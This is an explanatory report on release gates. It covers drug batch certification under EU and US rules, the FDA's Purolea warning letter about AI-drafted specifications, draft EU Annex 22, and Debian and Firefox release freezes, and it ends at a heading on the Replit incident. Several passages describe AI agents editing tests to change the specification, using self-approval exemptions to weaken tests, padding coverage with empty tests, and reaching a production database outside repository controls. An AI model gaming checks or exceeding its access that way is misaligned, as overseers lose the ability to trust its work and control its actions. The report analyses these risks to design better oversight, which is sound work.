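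The QP generally has some discretion over how the company made the medicine, but almost none over the requirements the finished medicine must meet. This seems a sensible rule for other gates too. For example, a team might let an agent skip a routine step after a documented failure, but still require the program to pass all its final tests.

### The US quality control unit

In the United States, the final decision belongs to a department. The federal rules, available in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), require each manufacturer to have a *quality control unit* with authority over almost everything that enters or leaves production. Three sections of the rules cover most of the release process:

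- Section 211.22 gives the unit authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, unfinished materials and finished drugs. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications.
- Section 211.165 requires laboratory evidence, before release, that each batch meets its final specifications. The company must reject a batch that fails. It may reprocess the material, but the result has to meet the standards before anyone can use it.
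- Section 211.192 requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records before release. Someone must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already gone out, and must include other batches that may have the same problem.

The record review can catch problems that laboratory tests miss. Suppose a batch should yield between 97% and 101% of the theoretical quantity but yields only 94%. Even if every sampled tablet passed its tests, the company would still have to find out where the missing material went. The batch record should help, since it lists the equipment used, the weight and source of each ingredient, and the people who performed and checked each significant step.

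The US rules also put gates throughout production. Ingredients stay in quarantine until the quality control unit releases them, and a second person checks that release before an ingredient goes into a batch. The unit also approves or rejects unfinished material, for example at the end of a significant phase. A bad ingredient should therefore never reach the final review.

The biggest difference between the US and EU rules is who is responsible for the decision. The US rules accept any suitable combination of education, training and experience, and they don't require one specially qualified individual to certify each batch, so a department can keep working when somebody is ill. An EU certificate names one person, which makes it harder for staff to claim afterward that they each thought someone else had checked the batch.

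Automation can already replace some of the human checking. When approved equipment weighs or adds an ingredient, the eCFR requires only one person to verify the work instead of two. The US warning letter to a company named Purolea and the EU's draft Annex 22 are both partly about how much more of this checking AI could replace.

### Real-time release testing

One objection to a gate at the end of production is that it is slow and finds defects late. The batch waits in quarantine for laboratory results, and if it fails, the company has already made the whole batch. US rules make an exception for short-lived radioactive medicines, which the manufacturer may release before the sterility tests are complete, as long as it finishes the tests as soon as possible.

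The final test may not be very good at finding defects. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) points out that a sterility test covers only a few units from a large batch, and that some microbes won't grow in the material the laboratory uses. The test can therefore detect only major failures.

A simple calculation shows how serious the sampling problem is. If a share *c* of the units is contaminated and the laboratory tests *n* units chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one contaminated unit is:

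1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Testing 20 units has about an 88% chance of detecting contamination if a tenth of the batch is contaminated. The chance falls to about 2% if one unit in a thousand is contaminated, even though a batch of 100,000 would then contain 100 contaminated units. These figures assume that the test never misses a contaminated unit, so the real chances are lower.

*Real-time release testing* lets a manufacturer use measurements from production in place of tests on the finished product. One form of it, *parametric release*, is allowed only for medicines sterilized in their final containers with moist heat, dry heat or ionizing radiation. Staff measure how many microbes are present before sterilization, then monitor conditions such as temperature, pressure and time while the sterilizer runs. At least two independent systems must check the sterilization record, either two people or a person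 and a validated computer system. If everything is within the approved limits, the company can release the batch without testing the final product for sterility.

Regulators must authorize real-time testing before a manufacturer can adopt it, and the manufacturer needs scientific evidence that the measurements accurately predict the quality of the finished product. The *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025) involves both the experts who assess a medicine's quality and the inspectors who visit factories. The approved method may replace all the final tests or only certain ones. The manufacturer also needs a plan for sensor failures.

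The European Commission also forbids companies to switch methods to avoid a bad result. If the real-time results fail, or are heading toward failure, the company can't use a final test instead. Similarly, it can't use a passed sterility test to override a failure in the sterilizer data. Otherwise a company could try both methods and rely on whichever one the batch passed.

Real-time testing removes the wait for some laboratory results and can reveal a problem while production is still running, but the QP still has to certify the batch before release. The same approach might work for agents if a reviewer could judge a program partly from a log of how the agent wrote it. Someone would first have to show that the log predicts defects, which would likely be much harder than showing that enough heat kills microbes.

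### What the gate presupposes

The laboratory tests a small number of tablets, but the QP certifies the whole batch. That makes sense only if the untested tablets are like the tested ones, so the company must *validate* the process by showing that it consistently gives the intended result. If the company changes the process, it must evaluate the impact before the QP can certify the batch. Agents are harder to validate because their tasks differ so much and an agent may approach the same task differently the next time.

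The gate also needs a specification that is set before the batch is made. In the EU, a manufacturer that wants a looser limit has to apply to change its marketing authorization, so it can't simply relax the limit to save a batch that has already failed. Under US rules, the company's own quality control unit approves specifications, but any change still has to go through a written review. Software projects often have much vaguer specifications, and an agent that can edit the tests can effectively change the specification as well as the program.

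Finally, the person who certifies a batch has to be free to refuse. Many QPs work for the manufacturer whose batches they certify, and a license holder with the right qualifications can even act as the QP. But the law protects the QP's ability to do the job. The European Union directive makes the QP responsible for each batch, whatever the QP's relationship with the manufacturer. The manufacturer must provide the necessary facilities. It must also tell the authorities immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly, so it couldn't quietly dismiss one for refusing to sign.

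Batch release is stronger on accountability than on independence. One stated purpose of Annex 16 is to make the QPs involved in a batch easy to identify if a defect or recall needs investigation. If the paracetamol proved defective, investigators could find the German QP who certified the batch and the Irish QP who confirmed the pressing.

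## AI in drug manufacturing: the Purolea warning letter and the draft EU rules

Checking a batch against a specification protects patients only if the specification is sound. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, used AI to write its specifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the factory in October 2025 and sent the company a warning letter on 2 April 2026. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a subsection on "inappropriate use" of AI in drug manufacturing.

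### What FDA found

Purolea told the inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents wrote three kinds of document:

- specifications for the finished drugs
- procedures for staff to follow
- master production or control records, the templates from which a manufacturer prepares the record of each batch

The FDA found that the company had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance, which was the job of its quality control unit.

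Purolea had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it, which FDA calls "overreliance".

The FDA redacted the agent's name from the public letter and didn't describe what the agent could do. It may have been an ordinary chatbot with no tools. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), guesses that it was an off-the-shelf commercial product.

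Purolea had already stopped making drugs when FDA sent the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for work that the manufacturing rules cover, any output or recommendation from an agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. FDA also asked for notice before production resumes and advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. Some of its drugs were still on the market and had not expired, so FDA asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications.

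Most of the other violations had no obvious connection with AI. The inspector saw insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the factory, and a loading door opened straight from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea sold finished products without testing them for microbes, and it relied on suppliers' certificates of ingredient quality without establishing that they were reliable. The quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

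A company that had never used AI could have received most of this letter. The AI-written specifications may have left out the microbiological tests and so contributed to that violation, but FDA doesn't say so.

### An agent that wrote the standards

The agent wrote the standards by which people would judge every batch, though FDA doesn't accuse it of releasing one. A mistake in those standards is harder to catch at the end of production. For example, a specification for a skin cream might cover its color, weight and active ingredient but set no limit on bacteria. A contaminated batch could meet every requirement, and a careful reviewer who compared the test results with the specification would pass it, along with any later batch that had the same problem.

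The specification therefore needs its own gate before production starts. US rules provide for that gate and for a later review of batch records, but Purolea's quality unit did neither job properly. An agent's mistake could pass through both gates.

The missing validation is harder to catch than a wrong number, because a reviewer reading the document will notice the omission only if they already know the requirement. FDA's demand that the quality unit clear all agent output works well for wrong numbers but less well for omissions. By the company's account, the agent had produced nothing about validation for the unit to clear. The advice to bring in a qualified consultant comes closer to addressing omissions.

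Richardson thinks the problem was that nobody reviewed the AI-drafted documents and nobody at the company knew enough about manufacturing rules to recognize a mistake. She thinks FDA has no objection to AI drafting documents, and the letter supports this reading because FDA sets a condition for future use of AI instead of forbidding it.

A software team could make Purolea's mistake by asking a coding agent which checks a release needs and then running only those. If people had independently written a list of required checks, the team could at least see which ones the agent missed.

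### What draft Annex 22 permits

European regulators have proposed a stricter rule. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on Annex 22, a proposed annex on AI for its manufacturing guide. According to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working under EMA wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of regulators.

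The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is only six pages long. It deals with models that learned from data and that manufacturers use in *critical* applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model in a critical application has to meet two conditions:

- It must be *static*, so it doesn't go on learning from new data while in use.
- It must be *deterministic*, so identical inputs always give identical outputs.

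Under the draft EU rules, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Because the draft names them, a manufacturer presumably couldn't get around the exclusion by setting up a language model to always give the same answer to the same input.

Determinism makes test results easier to rely on later. If a model always gives the same result for the same photograph of a tablet, a result that was correct in testing will still be correct next month. But if the model gets a photograph wrong, it will make the same mistake every time.

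For models that meet both conditions, the draft sets out a demanding approval process. Suppose a manufacturer wants a camera system to reject chipped tablets, a job that people do now:

1. An expert in the process describes the task and the images the model will see, including rare ones, and approves the description before testing starts.
2. The expert also sets the passing score, which must be at least as high as the performance of the current process. If human inspectors catch 96% of chipped tablets, the model has to catch at least 96%.
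3. Staff test the model on data that its developers have never had access to.
4. The system records which features of an image led to each rejection, and a reviewer checks that they are relevant. A model that reacts to shadows instead of chips should fail here.
5. The manufacturer considers having the model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low.
6. Once the model is in use, staff monitor its performance and watch for images unlike those in the tests.

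This is a release gate for the model itself. As in batch release, someone sets the standard before seeing the results. The second step may be the hardest in practice. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organizations have never measured how often their people get the job wrong.

Drapeau also notes that the word "agent" never appears in the draft. An agent built on a language model counts as generative AI, which would keep it out of critical applications. The draft doesn't settle whether writing a specification, as Purolea's agent did, is a critical application. A specification determines which batches pass, which looks like a direct impact on product quality, but a manufacturer could reply that the impact is indirect because a person has to approve the document first. FDA's letter does settle the matter for Purolea by allowing the agent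 to write the document as long as the quality unit clears it.

### Human review as a substitute for testing

Under the draft, manufacturers may still use language models in non-critical work, as long as qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose. This arrangement is usually called *human-in-the-loop*.

In critical applications, a manufacturer may test a permitted model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. The manufacturer must then include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any other manual task, and keep records of the reviews. The person may need to check every output, depending on the risk and how much the model has been tested.

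Many organizations promise that a human will check an AI system's output. The draft EU rules also require someone to check the human reviewer, which is unusual.

Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a serious problem. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that a client built to read reports of manufacturing deviations and propose a risk rating for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the ratings by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked terms from the training data, such as "sterile", the tool gave a low or medium rating, even for some deviations that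 should have been high risk.

Nobody could have seen the pattern in a single rating. A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time could miss a pattern in the same way, so a gate on individual actions probably also needs a regular review of many past approvals.

### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation closed in October 2025. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reports from an April conference that many commenters objected to banning particular technologies outright. They wanted the rule to depend on what manufacturers use a model for and how well they control the risks.

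One critic, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), argues in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* that the draft names risk management as a principle but then appears to sort AI applications into two classes. At the February meeting, industry associations asked EMA to consider allowing language models even in critical applications, under a robust risk-based framework, but the regulators there took no position.

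By May they seemed more open to a change. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group at EMA, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and toward a model's impact on products and patients.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and the drafting group reviewed the experts' contributions in private on the second. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the event page, lists the questions that EMA put to the experts, and several of them are skeptical:

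- How reliably can guardrails (technical limits on what a model may do or output) prevent or contain invented facts and wrong recommendations?
- What has to happen when a guardrail fails?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough?
- What risks arise if the guardrails run on equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control?

EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but industry associations led the open day. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns each of the six topics to a presenter from ISPE or one of two other industry bodies, EFPIA and PDA. Different presenters might have spent more time on the case for exclusion.

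The timetable has slipped. In February, EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the inspectors to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 for publication. In early November, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, so the exclusion of language models is only a proposal. Regulators are openly reconsidering it, and manufacturers don't yet know whether it will stay in the final text.

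### Exclusion or a rule based on risk

The case for excluding language models starts with how they fail. An ISPE article on the Danish Medicines Agency's views raises the concerns that these models can present false information confidently and that their training favors giving an answer over indicating uncertainty. The agency's views matter here because one of its staff leads the drafting group.

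Drapeau, who doesn't think the ban is the main issue, nevertheless provides some of the best arguments for it. Four of the draft's own controls are hard to apply to a language model:

| Control in the draft | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|
| Test data that the developers never used | The manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't show that the test cases were absent |
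| A record of what led to each decision | The model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer |
| A confidence threshold | The model can assign a high probability to a sentence that is false |
| Control over changes to the model | A supplier that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer noticing |

The last difficulty is partly contractual, and a manufacturer could avoid it by running its own copy of a model. The other three are harder to resolve.

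The case for a risk-based rule is that the draft treats very different uses alike. It accounts for risk by separating critical from non-critical applications, but within critical applications, what is allowed depends only on the type of model. A language model that points out possible gaps in a batch record for a person to check could fall under the same ban as one that releases the batch. FDA has taken a risk-based approach. According to Drapeau, under its draft guidance of January 2025, companies assess in seven steps whether a model is credible for one defined use.

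Drapeau adds that drug factories have always depended on people, who are highly variable. Two inspectors can reach different conclusions from the same facts. Regulators require training, procedures, monitoring and a named person who is accountable, but they have never required people to be deterministic.

Drapeau would treat AI similarly, and borrows a test from the manufacture of sterile medicines. In an *aseptic process simulation*, staff run the whole production process with a nutrient medium in place of the medicine. If anything grows in the medium, the run has failed, and the result applies to the people and the equipment together. By analogy, a manufacturer would qualify one person to use one version of one AI system for one task, and would reassess the qualification if any of these changed.

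The comparison with people has limits. Drapeau concedes that a reviewer sees a finished document but no reliable record of how the model produced it, and that people tend to trust automated output too much. A risk-based rule would depend heavily on reviewers, but Purolea didn't review its documents adequately, and the quality team in Bhandari's example reviewed every rating and still missed the error.

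But the exclusion probably would not have prevented either failure. Purolea was already breaking rules it didn't know about, so one more rule would probably have made little difference. The rating tool failed because its owner used it at a site that wasn't covered by its training data, which can happen with a static, deterministic model too.

A risk-based rule therefore seems better in principle, provided that manufacturers have to measure how well their reviewers perform. Drapeau suggests tests such as whether a reviewer can spot an invented reference, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A manufacturer could plant such errors among real documents and count how many get through. Until manufacturers have these measurements, keeping language models out of decisions like batch release looks reasonable, because a mistake there may reach patients before anyone notices it.

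## Software release trains: permissions that narrow as the release date nears

A drug manufacturer can hold a batch in quarantine for as long as the Qualified Person needs. Many software projects instead set the release date first and ship whatever is ready by then, a practice developers call a *release train*. Releases follow a schedule, and a change that misses one waits for the next. In an early description of Firefox development, Mozilla wrote that each release "happens regardless of whether a given feature is ready".

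The timetable makes late changes risky. Testers have two months to find out what broke if a developer rewrites part of a program two months before the release, but only one day if the rewrite happens the day before. Projects therefore tend to restrict changes in stages as the date approaches.

Firefox and Debian do this on very different timescales. Firefox releases a new version every two weeks, while Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from roughly 42,000 software packages, releases one about every two years. Debian also follows the release-train model less strictly, because it announces most of its freeze dates well in advance but sets the release date only near the end.

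### Debian's four freezes

A Debian package's maintainers upload each new version to a collection named "unstable". Software then moves the version to "testing", the collection that will become the next release. Debian calls this move *migration* and enforces a freeze mainly at this step. Outside a freeze, the release team does not review migrations. A new version migrates after two, five or ten days, depending on its priority, unless it fails an automatic check, such as the one for new *release-critical* bugs. Debian's *Policies Overview* defines these as bugs serious enough to keep a package out of the next stable release.

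According to Debian's *Lifecycle Overview*, the first freeze comes about 18 months into the cycle. Debian 13 came out on 9 August 2025, and Cafiero (2026), in *Bits & Bobs*, reports that Debian 14 should follow in mid-2027. That would put its first freeze in early 2027, although Debian had listed no freeze dates for it by August 2026. The latest complete example is therefore the freeze for Debian 13:

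| Stage | Start in 2025 | What it still admits |
|---|---|---|
| Transition and toolchain freeze | 15 March | Most changes, but nothing large or disruptive, nothing that forces other packages to change, and no changes to the tools that build packages |
| Soft freeze | 15 April | Small, targeted fixes to packages already in testing, after at least 10 days |
| Hard freeze | 17 May | The same fixes after 20 days, but only for less important packages with good automated tests; all others need the release team's consent |
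| Full freeze | 27 July | Only changes that the release team has reviewed |
| Last week | About 2 August | Critical fixes |

These rules come from Debian's freeze policy for version 13. The policy scheduled the hard freeze for 15 May, but Melara reported on Debian's news feed that the freeze began two days later. The rule for the last week comes from a release team email that Linux Compatible republished.

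Debian asks maintainers to follow the rules of the first freeze, which "are not enforced in an automated way". During the soft freeze, software blocks new packages and imposes the ten-day wait, but maintainers mostly decide for themselves whether a fix is small enough. If a maintainer breaks the rules later in the freeze and other software stops working, the release team may remove the package without warning. The package can't come back after the soft freeze has begun, so it would miss the release and probably wait another two years. A volunteer who has looked after a package for a decade has good reason to avoid that, but the risk may not deter an AI agent.

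During the hard freeze, Debian restricts changes to packages according to how much damage they could do. It automatically removes most packages that have release-critical bugs, along with any packages that depend on them. But *key packages* are exempt from automatic removal, so a bug in one can delay the entire release, and every change to them therefore needs consent. Other packages face fewer restrictions if they have automated tests, since a test can catch a fault without taking a reviewer's time.

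Removals continue throughout the freeze. This makes sense because removing a broken program rarely creates a new fault, but adding a repaired version might.

### How a maintainer asks for an exception

Suppose that during the hard freeze, a maintainer learns that an image viewer crashes when it opens certain photographs. The viewer has no automated tests, so the fix can't migrate on its own. The maintainer has to ask for an *unblock*:

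1. The maintainer makes a fix and produces a list of every difference between the version in testing and the new one.
2. They file a public request that includes this list, describes the crash and explains how they know the fix works.
3. The release team approves the request, refuses it or asks for more information.
4. If the team approves, the migration software runs its remaining checks and moves the package.

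In the first step, Debian reviews everything that would change in testing, so that approving a fix doesn't also let in unreviewed changes. Suppose the maintainer had also redesigned the viewer's menu in unstable, and the redesign had not reached testing before the freeze. A comparison with the previous upload to unstable would show only the crash fix, but approving it would let in the new menu too. Under Debian's review, the maintainer would have to remove the new menu before the fix could be approved.

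Debian also asks maintainers not to rearrange or clean up code during the freeze. A fix should contain only the changes needed to solve the problem. Debian would refuse a request from a coding agent that tidied the surrounding functions while repairing a bug, even if the tidying improved the code.

Some maintainers want to bring in a whole new release from the program's original developers, which usually contains many unrelated changes. Debian's *forky moreinfo questions and reject reasons*, a guide for the next release, allows this only as a rare exception. The maintainer has to explain what the developers changed, how they test and what could go wrong. The guide says of maintainers, "They should convince themselves 100%, so they can convince us." It also says that an unblock, the release team's consent, doesn't override the other checks. If the new version of the image viewer breaks another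 package's tests, it stays out even with an unblock.

A shortage of reviewers shapes much of this process. Every unrelated change takes their time away from other requests. Some requests go unanswered for a long time. According to the guide, this may be because they should be rejected and nobody wants to do it. Leaving a request unanswered is at least safe, since a package that needs an unblock stays where it is until someone approves it.

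The release team has also had rules for itself. Debian's *freeze excemption handling* (2006), an email to the team, required even team members to request exceptions in public and told them not to review their own patches. The team can still bend its rules. The policy for Debian 13 promised at least 14 days' notice of the full freeze, but the team announced it on 19 July, eight days before it began. In the email, which Linux Compatible republished, the team acknowledged that the notice was shorter than it had wanted and said it didn't want to delay the release.

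### Firefox: one patch from Nightly to release

Firefox moved from a four-week to a two-week release cycle with version 155 on 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). TechSpot reports that a Mozilla director called the faster schedule an "experiment". Chrome has made the same change, starting with version 153, according to Google's announcement, *Fresher features, faster fixes*.

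Mozilla keeps three main copies, or *branches*, of the Firefox code. Developers add changes to the first, and Mozilla builds a test version from it, Firefox Nightly, every 12 hours. Mozilla builds Firefox Beta, for developers and early adopters, from the second branch, and the version most people use from the third. Every two weeks, Mozilla moves the contents of the first branch into the second.

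Take a made-up patch that stops Firefox from losing a user's tabs after a crash. Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* gives the milestones by week and weekday. Counting in days from the start of a development cycle, they work out like this:

| Day | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 0 | A new Nightly cycle begins, and the patch enters the main branch after review |
| 8 | Last day to add risky patches or turn on new features |
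| 13 | Nobody may change or delete text that users see, so that translators can finish |
| 14 | The code moves to Beta |
| 26 | Deadline for moving security fixes into Beta |
| 28 | Mozilla builds the release candidate, which becomes the final version unless testers find a significant problem |
| 33 | A quarter of users get the new version |
| 35 | Everyone else gets it |

The patch takes almost five weeks to reach users if it enters on the first day, and less than three if it enters just before the move to Beta.

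If the developer finishes the patch on day 15, it has missed the train by a day, and the version in Beta will go out with the bug. The developer can request an *uplift*, which copies the patch into Beta ahead of schedule. The *Pocket Guide* recommends first considering whether the fix could wait for the next release, which is rarely more than two weeks away, or whether Mozilla could turn off the faulty feature instead of repairing it. If either is possible, the developer usually shouldn't request an uplift.

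This developer decides to go ahead, since people are losing their tabs. The patch normally has to be in the main branch already, so that Nightly users have tried it. Mozilla's *Patch uplifting rules* list what the request has to cover:

- what users will experience if Mozilla declines
- whether automated tests cover the code
- whether anyone has confirmed the fix in Nightly, and whether it needs testing by hand
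- what other patches it depends on
- how risky it is, and why
- whether it changes any text that needs translation

A developer asking to move a patch into Beta must explain why the risk is low, not just write "low risk". Mozilla's example of a good answer is that the patch changes one line of styling on the settings page. Software checks whether the patch fits the code in Beta (Mozilla's *Release Management/Requesting an Uplift*), and a release manager accepts or rejects Beta requests daily. A release manager or a "sheriff", not the developer, copies an approved patch into Beta, and the record of the change includes the approver's name (Mozilla's *The Firefox release process*).

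The reviewers also look at which part of the browser the patch touches. Mozilla rates styling as low risk, but graphics, memory management and JavaScript as high risk. It adds that 56% of performance-related changes caused regressions, where something stopped working as it had before. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), a study of Mozilla's uplifts, supports this approach, finding that patches to certain components or from certain developers were more likely to cause faults.

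Scrutiny increases as the release approaches. In roughly the last two weeks, reviewers should consider only fixes important enough to justify an extra release. Mozilla wrote this rule for the four-week cycle, and on the new schedule it would leave only about the first five days of Beta for ordinary fixes. Once a version is public, candidate fixes usually address widespread crashes, security problems or faults that affect many users.

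One exemption in the rules lets developers approve their own patches if they change only tests or other files that don't affect the finished browser. This saves time with people, but it would be unwise for agents because an agent could use it to weaken the tests.

### Turning features on and off outside the train

Mozilla often ships unfinished features turned off in the public version of Firefox. It can later turn a feature on for a chosen group of users, or turn it off again, without releasing an update. The code can therefore be on users' computers before it takes effect, much like a certified batch of medicine that nobody has yet transferred to saleable stock.

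This lets a team finish a feature over several release cycles, so it has less reason to rush. It also lets anyone who controls these switches change how Firefox behaves long after the code has passed its last gate. Mozilla can also update two built-in extensions separately from the browser. A project that lets agents write code but restricts releases would need to restrict access to its switches too.

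### Why late changes need more evidence

Release teams become stricter because less time remains to find a mistake, even if the developers are as careful as before. The *Release Engineering Team Change Request Requirements* of FreeBSD, another free operating system, explains that "obviously correct" patches sometimes turn out to be wrong even after several people have reviewed them. Near a release, FreeBSD refuses to fix purely theoretical problems.

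A simple model shows how quickly the standard rises. Suppose a change has probability *p* of containing a serious fault, testers have probability *d* of finding that fault on any given day, and *t* days remain. The probability that the fault reaches users is:

p × (1 − d)ᵗ

If *p* is 5% and *d* is 10%, the risk to users is about 0.6% with 20 days left, 1.7% with 10 days left and 4.1% with 2 days left. To keep the risk at 0.6% with 2 days left, *p* would have to be about 0.75%. The maintainer would need to show that the change was nearly seven times less likely to be faulty.

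The real *d* varies. Some faults appear only when millions of people use the software, and a small group of testers may never find them, even with extra days. Still, the model helps explain why Debian makes packages wait longer as the freeze goes on.

The benefit of a change and the wait for the next release also matter. Critical fixes stay possible even in the last week before a Debian release, because fixing a common crash can justify a 4% risk that tidying a menu would not. Firefox can refuse most requests because its next train leaves in two weeks, whereas a new Debian package that misses the freeze may wait two years. An important repair to an existing package usually waits much less, because Debian updates its stable version about every two months.

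### How repositories enforce the rules

Most software teams use the controls in the service that stores their code, such as GitHub, rather than writing their own migration software. Two of GitHub's controls are relevant here.

A *protected branch* accepts only changes that meet set conditions. GitHub can require a minimum number of approvals, passing automated tests, and approval from the people responsible for the affected files. It can also cancel existing approvals when somebody adds new code, which is a direct form of version binding. Another setting makes the branch read-only, which gives a freeze an enforcement point.

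A *deployment environment* is a place where code runs, such as a testing system or production, the live system that customers use. GitHub can pause an automated deployment to production until a designated reviewer approves it, and can prevent the person who started the deployment from approving it. GitHub can also withhold the production passwords until the reviewer approves. Without them, an agent can't deploy by another route.

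Both controls have gaps. Administrators can bypass many of the rules unless the team turns that option off, so an agent working under an administrator's account could too. The controls also cover only actions that go through GitHub, so they would not have helped in the Replit incident, in which an agent could reach the production database directly.

Branches also avoid the constant updates to individual permissions that phase gates can otherwise require. Firefox has stricter rules for its Beta branch than for its main branch, and they apply to code when it moves to Beta. Debian instead keeps a single testing collection and tightens the rules on set dates, so someone has to reconfigure the software at each stage.

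In May 2026, Debian's software began blocking new packages that aren't *reproducible*, according to Levsen (2026) in *bits from the release team (Debian)*. A package is reproducible if anyone who builds it from the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical result. This lets people confirm that the program they install matches the code that reviewers could read. For packages already in testing, the software also blocks new versions that are no longer reproducible. Levsen expects it to take a few more years before an entire Debian release is reproducible.

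### The evidence against approvals

The best-known evidence against approval gates comes from DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google. DORA surveys people who work in software about their team's practices and results. It measures performance by how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach production, how often changes cause failures and how quickly the team recovers. It groups respondents by performance level and looks for practices associated with each level.

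DORA's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, based on about 1,000 responses, found that teams that needed approval for significant changes from a senior manager or a review board outside the team were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Low performers made up 12% of the sample. The report found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. In *Accelerate* (2018), a book based on earlier surveys, Forsgren, Humble and Kim had reported that outside approval correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate.

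If outside approval made changes much safer, some sign of it should have appeared in the failure rates. DORA's explanation is that a board far from the work can't understand a complex change well enough to spot its faults, and that waiting for approval encourages teams to release changes in large, risky batches. It recommends peer review during development, backed by automated tests.

But the surveys can't establish that approvals cause poor performance, because a company may introduce a review board after its changes keep failing. Respondents also reported their own results and weren't a random sample of software teams. The finding is about boards that routinely approve changes. Firefox's release managers are also outside the developer's team, but they know the product, answer within about a day and review only patches that can't wait for the next train.

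### The case against freezes

Stopping all deployments is the instinctive response to an outage, but it also stops bug fixes and security patches, according to Netflix engineers Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan in the program entry for their November QCon San Francisco talk, *The Freeze Paradox* (2026). They add that other teams keep writing code during the freeze, so the backlog reaches production all at once when it ends.

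The formula for the chance of finding a contaminated unit in a batch of medicine also gives the chance that a backlog of software changes will cause an outage. Suppose a freeze holds back 50 changes, each with a 2% chance of causing an outage. If engineers release them all together, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Releasing them one at a time would cause the same number of outages on average, but engineers would know which change to undo, whereas after a freeze they may have to search through 50.

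A freeze can still be worthwhile if it moves the risk to a better time. An online shop would rather have an outage in January than in the week before Christmas. Netflix's engineers say their approach works even during major incidents and high-traffic launches, but the program entry gives no outage figures from before or after the change, so it is hard to tell how much safer the approach is.

Until February 2026, Mozilla had a "soft freeze" at the end of each Nightly cycle, meant to discourage only a few risky changes. VanderMeulen (2026) explains in *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149* that Mozilla dropped it because developers treated it much more strictly than intended. They were also unsure when it started and ended, so they held back ordinary patches late in one cycle and early in the next.

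Mozilla then shortened the wait between releases for everyone. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced weekly small updates in May 2026 because fixes were waiting too long, and the two-week cycle followed in September. A shorter cycle gives developers less reason to ask for exceptions, so Mozilla can be strict about granting them.

But more frequent releases can also mean more work for support volunteers. Mozilla sees about 30% more support questions in the first ten days after a typical release. With a release every two weeks, the increase could last ten days out of every fourteen, and Mozilla warns that its volunteers could burn out.

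Debian can't release every two weeks, but it also tries to keep its strictest stages short. While planning the freeze for version 12, Debian (2022) said that if there were serious delays, it would rather lift the freeze, at least partly, than stay frozen for a long time.

### Narrower gates

Few of these critics want to remove every check. Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with rules that depend on the service. According to QCon San Francisco, the system classifies each service by how important it is and how much else would fail with it. Automated gates then use test coverage and a score for how confident the engineers can be in the deployment. A team can bypass the controls when a low-risk change has to go out, but the system records every bypass. This resembles Debian's unblock, except that the team closest to the service makes more of the decisions.

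Gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Netflix first releases a change to a small part of its system, called a *canary* release, and then staggers the rest by region. Mozilla releases each new version of Firefox to a quarter of users for the first two days. If something goes wrong, it can stop automatic updates for everyone else, but users who already have the faulty version keep it until a fix arrives.

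This works well for a browser because most faults do modest harm to each user and show up in crash reports. It would work less well for an agent that deletes records or sends confidential emails, because even one such action can do serious harm, and there may be nothing to measure until somebody complains. A gate before those actions take effect still seems necessary, even if it is slow.

Automated checks scale better than human reviewers, which matters more now that, according to Jain and Narayan, AI-assisted teams are shipping more code, faster. DORA's objection to distant review boards would apply even more strongly to a board facing hundreds of agent-written changes a day. But an automated gate is only as reliable as its measurements. High test coverage is reasonable evidence of care when a person wrote the tests, since good tests take effort, but a coding agent can raise coverage in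 minutes with tests that run every line and check almost nothing.

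## The Replit incident: a code freeze that existed only as an instruction

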